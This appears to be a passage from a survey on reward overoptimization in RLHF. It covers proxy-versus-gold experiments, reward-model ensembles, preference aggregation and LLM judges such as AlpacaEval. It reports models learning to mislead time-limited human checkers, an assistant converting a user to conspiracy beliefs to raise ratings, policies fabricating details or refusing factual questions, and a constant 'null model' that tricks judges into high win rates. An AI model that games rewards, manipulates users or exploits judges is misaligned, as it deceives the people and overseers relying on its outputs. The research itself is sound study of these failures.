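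### How much data a divergence budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They studied how far a policy should move from its starting point when its reward model was trained on M comparisons.

Their theory treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy that may diverge by K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever limit is tighter caps the gain in gold score:

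$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this cap, so the gain grows roughly like √min{log M, K}. They recommend that K scale with log(pM), since a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. If K equals log(pM), doubling the data raises the divergence budget by only about 0.7 nats.

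The researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses, then fitted several formulas to those peaks. With the 0.6B proxy and clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%.

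Across all ten combinations of proxy, label noise and optimization method, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variance. The lower figures come from noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. The evidence is strong that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker on the exact formula, because log M fitted slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels. With clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies.

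The fits also test only part of the recommendation, because they concern the height of the peak and not its location, which the advice about K depends on. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. A researcher who adds comparisons on the same prompts might get a different curve. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and training policies against the proxies to future work.

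How far the gold score falls after its peak also depends on the training settings. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used the average of two 8B reward models as the gold standard and trained with reinforcement learning and an ordinary KL penalty. The gold score leveled off, dropping by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. A researcher who defined overoptimization as a falling gold score would have missed most of it in this experiment.

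### Conflicting and changing preferences

A reward model gives each response one score, even when the people whose choices it learned from disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training combines their conflicting preferences by Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. A reward model that scores responses this way ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. That may be a sensible compromise, but once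 the score becomes the gold standard, a move from B to A counts as a loss and the results don't show that anyone disagreed.

Adding noise to the labels does not necessarily reproduce the disagreement among human annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they mostly agreed. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the chance of a flipped label depended on the gap between gold scores. The noise therefore fell mainly on pairs that the gold model scored similarly, which may not be the pairs people disagree about.

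Preferences also change, sometimes because of the AI system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. An assistant that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will accept the initial penalty and convert him, as long as the interaction lasts more than two steps.

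An assistant that maximizes ratings based on Bob's original preferences will leave him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, maximizing those ratings means keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

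Researchers who use a frozen gold model adopt the second rule without discussion, because the model judges all later outputs by the preferences it learned in training. The model also can't show whether a policy is changing what people want, because the policy's outputs don't change the model's standards.

### People who can be misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured separately whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and how the reward model scores it. They could do this because their two tasks had known answers. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs that had to pass a set of tests. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program.

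After RLHF, human approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the questions and 14.3 points for the programs, while correctness barely improved. People also became worse at spotting errors. With a reward model trained specifically for the question task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

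A gold model stands in for both the person giving feedback and the true quality of a response, so the two cannot differ within the experiment. If the gold model was trained on judgements from people who are swayed by confident arguments, making a wrong answer more persuasive raises its score and counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues named this mismatch between labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their work. Detecting it would require one evaluator that imitates fallible people and another that measures correctness, and correctness is much easier to measure for programs than for advice.

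### Errors that gold and proxy share

Gao and colleagues' experiment included a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When the proxy chose from 10 samples, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. When it chose from 30,000, it picked a muddled answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the worse answer as an improvement, though one question can't show how common this is.

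If the proxy and gold reward models overrate the same kind of answer, optimization finds more of it and both scores rise. The experiment can then understate overoptimization or miss it. This is more likely when the two models were trained similarly. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a T5 language model that differed only in their random seeds, and built several reward models from each copy. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. When one of them picked the best of several responses, others built from the same copy also tended to overrate its choice, while those built from different copies scored it significantly lower, and this difference persisted in larger models.

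Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that their larger evaluator might share errors with the proxies because it was trained on the same preference data, so they added a judge from another model family. Wang and colleagues also used gold models from two different families. The two models had a correlation of 0.925, and judges from a third family agreed with the combined gold score on about 86% of pairs. Whichever gold model they used as the standard, they found that proxies gave responses from their own model family a bonus of about 0.1 standard deviations. Agreement between evaluators is still limited evidence because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, disagreement can't reveal an error they all make.

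In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories and rated them with a gold judge, a 32B Qwen3 model that had learned from Reddit votes and gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Smaller Qwen3 models trained on the gold judge's labels served as proxies. The proxies that reasoned before each verdict matched the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the gold judge gave higher peak ratings to policies trained with the proxies that did not reason.

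Those proxies may train better writers, or they may share the gold judge's preferences, since they work the same way. Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare outputs from two of the settings, and it favored the non-reasoning side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to settle the question. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning side's highest-rated policy began with the same line. The gold judge could not detect this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time.

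## One open setup for reward overoptimization and the studies that reused it

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models, so outsiders could not rerun their experiments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the design from public parts and used it to test whether an ensemble of proxy reward models prevents overoptimization. Some later researchers reused parts of this open version, and others studied the same question with different materials, so we can check which conclusions about ensembles hold outside the original setup.

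### Rebuilding the experiment

The policy was a 1.4B Pythia model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 example responses. Coste and colleagues also made the proxies from Pythia models, replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. This left proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. AlpacaFarm supplied the instructions and the gold model, a 7B reward model trained on human preferences and about as large as the one Gao and colleagues used.

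The gold model labeled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 instructions. After training on these labels, the proxies picked the gold model's choice in 60% to 75% of held-out pairs. The researchers also made a second version of the dataset in which 25% of the labels were wrong, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

In the rebuilt experiment, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had in the original, and changing the size of the proxy or the amount of training data also had similar effects. The reproduction was qualitative, comparing the shapes of the curves but not the coefficients of Gao and colleagues' laws. It is still good evidence that overoptimization isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, because the policy, proxies, data and gold model were all different.

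Unlike Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to see in best-of-n sampling unless they added the noise. They attributed this to limited computing power. They drew at most 12,500 responses per prompt, about a fifth of Gao and colleagues' maximum, and even that took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, including the same wrong ones. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. If $R_i(q,a)$ is the score that proxy $i$ gives to response $a$ to prompt $q$, and there are $k$ proxies, the three ways of combining the scores are:

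$$R_{\text{mean}}(q,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(q,a)$$

$$R_{\text{worst-case}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a)$$

$$R_{\text{uncertainty-weighted}}(q,a) = R_{\text{mean}}(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(R_i(q,a) - R_{\text{mean}}(q,a)\bigr)^2$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, so responses that the proxies disagree about lose points. The number λ sets how many. Here are three responses with invented scores and λ = 0.5:

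| Scores from the five proxies | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Suppose the 6 in the first row is one proxy's error. The mean still ranks that response above the second, while both cautious formulas rank it below. If the third response should score a 1 and all five proxies make the same error, none of the formulas can detect it.

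The cautious formulas also need the proxies to score on the same scale, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The Bradley–Terry model only compares responses to the same prompt, so one proxy could score every response to a prompt three points higher than another and still express the same preferences. The minimum would then always be the lower-scoring proxy's score. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls scores toward zero to address this. Coste and colleagues describe only the usual training loss, so their worst-case ensembles may have been weaker than they could have been.

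### What the ensembles achieved

In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell after its peak when the researchers averaged the proxies' scores, but not when they used either cautious formula. This result is the basis for the abstract's claim that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization. The claim covers up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, and a decline could begin beyond that.

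The percentages overstate the improvement because reward scores have no natural zero. When the researchers compared gold scores prompt by prompt, the ensembles trained on noisy labels beat single proxies about 58% of the time. With the 1.3B proxies, the mean and uncertainty-weighted ensembles won 72% and 74% of these comparisons.

The results for PPO were weaker. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, and the result held when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably. The evidence therefore supports combining an ensemble with a KL penalty for PPO.

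Coste and colleagues also measured how much the proxies disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the uncertainty-weighted score. This suggests that the ensembles worked as intended, by steering the policy away from responses that only some proxies overrated. Checking loss on held-out data would not have been enough to find a safe single proxy, because the proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

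The noise condition probably overstates how much ensembles help with real annotation errors, though. Random wrong labels made the proxies disagree much more from the start, and ensembles can reduce that kind of error, which would explain why the benefit grew from 30% to 75%. A habit that human annotators share, such as preferring longer answers, would affect all five proxies alike, so an ensemble would do less to correct it.

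### A weaker conclusion from other models and labels

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google also tested ensembles of five reward models, using different tasks, models and labels. They concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

| | Open Pythia setup | Google's T5 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Following instructions | Dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, factual summaries of news articles |
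| Training labels | Gold model's choices, with none or 25% flipped | Human preferences, or labels for whether one text supports another |
| Policy | Pythia 1.4B | T5-large, or a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue |
| Proxies | Pythia, 7M to 1.3B parameters | T5, 220M to 3B parameters |
| Difference between ensemble members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Evaluator | The gold model that made the labels | A larger T5 model trained on the same labels, plus a PaLM 2 judge |
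| Most samples in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 for Reddit summaries, 32 for dialogue |

Ensembles helped here too, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit posts with the 3B proxies, the larger T5 evaluator scored the summary chosen by a single proxy above the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

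In reinforcement learning, the T5 evaluator's score sometimes fell while the score being optimized kept rising. This happened most with single proxies, and often with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, it happened only with the smallest proxies. The PaLM 2 judge, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator did.

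Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies wrote. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the risk of error. The ensembles did not prevent any of these changes, since their members all rewarded them.

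The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both found that reinforcement learning can overoptimize an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL penalties, including weak ones, while Coste and colleagues reported success with a particular small penalty. The best-of-n results hardly conflict, because choosing the best of 64 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, and ensembles did well in that range in both studies.

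Pretraining seeds can't explain why Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seeds, which made their ensemble members more diverse and should have led to better results.

The labels are a more likely cause, because Google's labels came from people and could reflect such shared habits. The slight preference for longer summaries in the Reddit data fits this explanation, but the preference for lists does not. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels gave the proxies no obvious reason to score them higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that proxies can all make the same errors on text far from their training data, and this could happen in the Pythia setup too.

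The two teams may also have reached different conclusions because they looked for different things. If AlpacaFarm's gold model scores lists highly, an ensemble that produced more of them would have looked successful to Coste and colleagues, who had no second judge. They did print a few answers, including some to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single proxy rambled about the airport being "a major hub". The cautious ensembles produced more varied answers, which the researchers counted as strong, but one put the airport 43 miles away and another put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A 1.4B model would make some of these mistakes anyway, but the example shows that a high gold score is weak evidence of accuracy.

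The formula for combining scores matters too. Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean when they tracked lists and length, although Coste and colleagues had already found the mean unsafe with noisy labels. Only three of the five proxies pushed the share of lists to about 50% when used alone, so an ensemble that took the minimum score might have produced fewer lists. But the minimum generally scored worse than the other formulas in the T5 experiments.

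Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is not established. Training the Pythia proxies on human labels would test the first explanation, and having a second judge score the resulting policies would test the second.

### What later studies kept and changed

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, wanted to make ensembles cheaper. Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one. They used a single model with three scoring layers, or heads, on top and took the lowest of the three scores. If F(x) is the shared model's internal representation of a prompt and response, and $H_i$ is the $i$-th head, the reward is

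$$\hat r(x) = \min_i H_i(F(x))$$

They chose the Alpaca instructions as their main dataset because "the most relevant prior work" on overoptimization, for which they cited Coste and colleagues, had focused on those instructions. This is direct evidence that an earlier study influenced their choice of dataset. They also used AlpacaFarm's code, but that may simply be because one of them, Xuechen Li, had helped build it.

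The models, however, came from OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. The policy and proxies used the 1.3B version, and the gold model used the 6.7B version. With a single proxy, PPO produced the familiar rise and fall in gold score. The three-headed model avoided most of the fall and did about as well as three separate reward models. The basic result therefore held with a different policy, proxies and gold model. The original setup used Pythia proxies and AlpacaFarm's gold model, which was built on LLaMA. In the OPT version, the proxies and gold model came from the same family, so it is more likely to miss errors that they share.

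Ahmed and colleagues used three ensemble members because, they wrote, prior work had found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four members, and little difference between four and five. The mistake probably didn't change the main result, but it made the full ensemble in the comparison weaker than the one the original study recommended.

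*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), kept less of the setup. Its method tries to keep the policy's text similar to the reward model's training data. The reward model has a second output, which estimates how likely each next word would be in that data. When the policy picks a word with an estimated probability below about 1 in 10,000, training gives that choice the lowest possible value.

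The main experiments used UltraFeedback, with a gold model built on Llama 3 8B and proxies built on three other models. The cautious ensembles, now with four members, still overoptimized in most cases, while the new method's gold score kept rising. Dai and colleagues used AlpacaFarm only in a secondary check. They trained another Llama 3 gold model, partly on GPT-4 preferences from AlpacaFarm, and used it to relabel 20,000 AlpacaFarm pairs for a 1.1B proxy. The worst-case ensemble overoptimized there too, and sooner than on UltraFeedback. The researchers attributed this to the smaller dataset, which had made the proxy less accurate.

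This may not be a failed replication of the claim about cautious ensembles, although it looks like one. The paper treats the KL penalty as a separate method, and its ensemble formulas do not include one. Coste and colleagues had also seen their ensembles overoptimize under PPO without a penalty. A fair test of their recommendation would have to combine the ensembles with a KL penalty.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a 7B reward model directly on UltraFeedback's labels and used GPT-4o instead of a gold model to compare the policies. The worst-case ensemble's win rate against the starting policy stayed fairly steady, at 53% halfway through training and 52% at the end. Ordinary PPO's win rate fell from 51% to 47%, while the new method's rose from 58% to 62%. The same kind of ensemble therefore failed in one of the paper's experiments but held up in another that used different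 proxies and a different evaluator.

### When every member makes the same mistake

The table of invented scores showed that no formula can correct an error all the proxies share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for ensembles that use the mean. They treat each proxy as a random draw from all the reward models a training procedure could produce. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy trained on the average of all those models, and the gap between their gold scores shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of proxies.

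To see why, split each proxy's score into three parts:

$$R_i = \text{gold score} + \text{shared error} + \text{individual error}_i$$

Averaging leaves the first two parts, including the shared error, unchanged however many proxies one adds. If the individual errors are independent, averaging five proxies reduces their typical size to 45% of what it was, and averaging 20 reduces it to 22%. Adding proxies therefore brings the policy closer to the best possible one only if the training procedure is right on average. Otherwise, a larger ensemble leads more reliably to the wrong goal.

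This plausibly explains why models trained with ensembles in the T5 experiments kept writing lists, but it isn't separate evidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles because they considered reward hacking and ensembling "well-established phenomena", citing the Gao, Coste and Eisenstein studies. The theorem also doesn't cover the cautious formulas, which can help if at least one proxy avoids the mistake or if the proxies make it to different degrees.

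The theorem also gives little information about how well a small ensemble will do. The bound behind it includes a multiplier that can grow very quickly as the KL penalty weakens. With scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier could be as high as five billion, which is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful about five proxies.

Wang and colleagues tried a more diverse ensemble, which took the lower score from two proxies built on different model families. They used none of the three public parts from the Pythia setup but kept its basic design of proxies and a gold standard. Judges from a third family preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for training on a single proxy with no correction. Answers grew to an average of 728 tokens, compared with about 420 with the single proxy.

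This ensemble failed even though its proxies had different pretraining, perhaps because both tended to score longer answers higher. Both were also trained on the same preference data. The result comes from only two training runs and an ensemble of two, so it doesn't contradict the success of five-member ensembles in the Pythia setup. It does show that taking the minimum of two scores can make a policy worse.

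The same experiments also show that the gold score can level off while the policies' behavior changes a great deal. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained with the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95% before training. Those trained with the Llama proxy invented less but became evasive, leaving 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, compared with 10% and 21% before training.

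The gold models scored responses that invented details much lower than responses that admitted uncertainty. But the training and test prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has few questions about things that don't exist, so inventing details barely affected the average gold score. A better gold model would not have fixed this without different prompts.

### Whether the setup narrowed the question

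Coste and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues each proposed or tested a way to correct the reward during training, and judged it mainly by whether the gold score kept rising. Public models, data and a gold evaluator made this easy to check. Finding out whether people preferred the final answers, or whether the answers were true, would have taken more work.

This is some evidence of narrowing, but the public parts don't seem to be the main reason for it. The score that people attached to them probably narrowed the research more, as with chess and minimax in Ensmenger's history. Gao and colleagues had already made the gold curve the standard result, and Coste and colleagues adopted it with the rest of the design. Later researchers kept the curve even when they replaced the Pythia models, the AlpacaFarm data and the gold evaluator.

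Dai and colleagues used the design to study where proxies go wrong. In one of their settings, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when responses stayed close to the proxy's training data, but on only 58% when they did not. Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would still help if people kept providing new feedback during training. One of them, Robert Kirk, later worked on *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. According to Wang and colleagues, that paper found that repeated rounds of RLHF reduce overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

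Wang and colleagues asked when better feedback is worth obtaining. They replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random 20% of training responses and added a penalty when the proxy score had been far too high. The judges then preferred the policy's answers to the starting policy's 71.4% of the time, up from 66.6%. Using the gold score for every response raised the figure to 75.7%. Using it on 20% of responses, with the penalty, therefore produced about half the gain of full gold feedback, whereas their ensemble of two proxies had made the answers worse.

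Researchers could ask broader questions, and several did. The focus was narrowest in the studies that compared corrections, which counted a flat or rising gold curve as success. By that standard, the policies that invented laws and companies would have counted as successes, as would those that stopped answering factual questions.

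## Language models as standard judges

AlpacaFarm's automatic test became a standard in its own right under the name AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues wanted test instructions like the ones people typed into a public demonstration of the Alpaca model. They could not release those for privacy reasons, so they built a set of 805 instructions from parts of five public datasets and checked that models ranked similarly on both sets. Typical instructions are requests for the causes of the Great Depression or for toys that encourage imaginative play.

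AlpacaEval turned the test into a public leaderboard in 2023. In its second version, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge. The score comes from four steps:

1. The tested model and the reference model each answer an instruction.
2. The judge sees the instruction and the two answers in random order, labeled m and M. The prompt asks which is best "from a human perspective" and tells the judge to reply with the label alone, so it gives no reasons.
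3. The probability that the judge assigns to the tested model's label counts as that model's share of a win. A probability of 70% counts as 0.7 wins.
4. The average over all 805 instructions is the win rate. The reference model gets 50% against itself.

### Cheap comparisons of training methods

AlpacaEval is a convenient way to test whether a new variant of DPO beats the old ones. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several such variants, describes the test as fast, cheap and replicable. Without it, small groups often could not make the comparison at all. Like AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, GPT-4 matches the human majority about as often as a single person does, according to figures in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* by Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024).

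The comparisons can look more precise than they are. *LSC-DPO* trains Llama 3 8B with its own method and ten others. Its own method has a length-corrected win rate of 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO and between 19.5% and 19.7% for three later methods. If every comparison were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 20% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The real error is probably smaller, because the judge outputs probabilities and all the methods are tested on the same instructions, but a half-point difference is still too small to rank DPO and the three later methods.

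The starting model and the preference labels can matter much more than the method. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* reprints a result in which DPO scored 48.2% when it started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and used newer labels. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note that SimPO took the same 8B model to 44.7% on the public leaderboard, ahead of the 70B version at 34.4%. They conclude that a small model outscoring a larger one from the same family on this test is not in itself evidence of a better algorithm.

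AlpacaEval's instructions are all in English. Like AlpacaFarm's, they each need only one reply, so a method that improves long conversations could look useless on AlpacaEval.

### Correcting for length

GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers 68% of the time, and human annotators did so 64% of the time. AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length because people had a similar bias. The leaderboard then gave developers a reason to exploit GPT-4's bias, which was easy to do. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible.

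Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\bigl(\underbrace{a}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{b\,\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{c\,g_x}_{\text{instruction}}\bigr)$$

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function makes additional length count for less as the difference grows. $g_x$ measures how hard instruction x is for the reference model. The regression estimates a, b and c separately for each tested model.

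The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model is as good as the reference, so that a and c are zero, but b is 1 and each of its answers is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. Its predicted raw win rate is 68%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompting styles. The ranking also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). As in AlpacaFarm's own validation, the models differed widely in quality, so the correlation is weak evidence that the test can order ten versions of the same 8B model.

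The correction can fail too. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model writes only long answers, the estimate for equal length is an extrapolation. Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their low quality to their length. In one test, this raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard in the final version reduced it to 12.2%.

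### A constant answer that beat the leaderboard

Zheng and colleagues tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Constant answers that praised themselves or told the judge to pick them won less than 1% of the time. The constant answer that succeeded confused the judge about what it was comparing. The researchers refined it by querying the judge with instructions from UltraFeedback, without using the 805 test instructions. Because the answer was short, length control raised its win rate above the raw 76.9%.

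Keeping the judge's prompt secret did not help much. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a text developed using only reworded versions of the prompt still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real one.

Anyone who can query a fixed judge can search for its mistakes, and researchers may do this unintentionally. When many groups keep the training methods that score highest, they select for the judge's errors as well as for quality, much as best-of-n sampling does with a reward model. This does not suggest that published win rates are fraudulent, and anyone who read the null model's output would notice the problem.

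### The judges that researchers use in 2026

Papers from 2026 use the same 805 AlpacaEval instructions but often different judges and reference models. The examples below include *S-SPPO* (2026), in which a model learns from comparisons between its own responses, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which uses ranked responses.

| Paper | Judge | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
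| *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo |
| *S-SPPO* | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, reported separately | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 |
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 | Davinci003 |
| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* | GPT-4.1 mini | The same model before preference training |

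Win rates from these papers aren't comparable because they are measured against different reference models. A 50% win rate means no improvement when the reference is the model's own starting point, but it would be an excellent result for a small model when the reference is GPT-4 Turbo. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the default judge and reference.

Changing the judge may affect scores more than rankings. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and all three judges gave the same order. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which studies cyclic preferences, uses GPT-4o mini as its judge and reports the same conclusions with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. One human annotator also agreed with GPT-4o mini on 88% of 500 pairs. However, scores can differ even between closely related judges. When a judge became unavailable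 during work on *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long tasks, its successor scored the same run at 77.3% instead of 80.4%.

A judge is least independent when it also produced the training data. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to write model answers, rate training responses and judge the results. Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers and rated the responses instead, with GPT-4o still judging, the gain was only 62% as large. The 70B model may produce worse training data, or GPT-4o may favor models trained on its own output. Tsai and colleagues cite a measure of such favoritism that averages about 24% when the same model produces the training data and judges the results, and 3% to 9% when two models from the same family do.

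Some researchers try to avoid model judges. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses code to score files, data fields and program behavior wherever possible, partly because new judge versions could change the ranking without anyone noticing. This approach seldom works for open-ended advice.

### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. Each of its 2,985 main items has a prompt, a good response and a worse one. The reward model scores the responses separately and passes if it scores the good one higher, so guessing gives 50%. The items cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Of the 358 ordinary chat items, 290 come from AlpacaEval, so RewardBench partly depends on another shared benchmark. Many of those 290 are easy, including 100 that compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca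 7B.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most items have one good response and three bad ones. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original, though some of the drop comes from the format, since guessing now gives only 25%. Scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones the team trained. Malik and colleagues took this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

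### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues had each of nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench choose preferred responses from samples by Llama 3.1 8B. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

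The best policy had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated between 1172 and 1176, so training with them brought no measurable benefit. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings, but the experiment included only nine reward models, all of them high-scoring, so this doesn't mean that high accuracy is harmful. Frick and colleagues' own benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, but they tried many metrics on those nine models, so some of that fit is probably luck.

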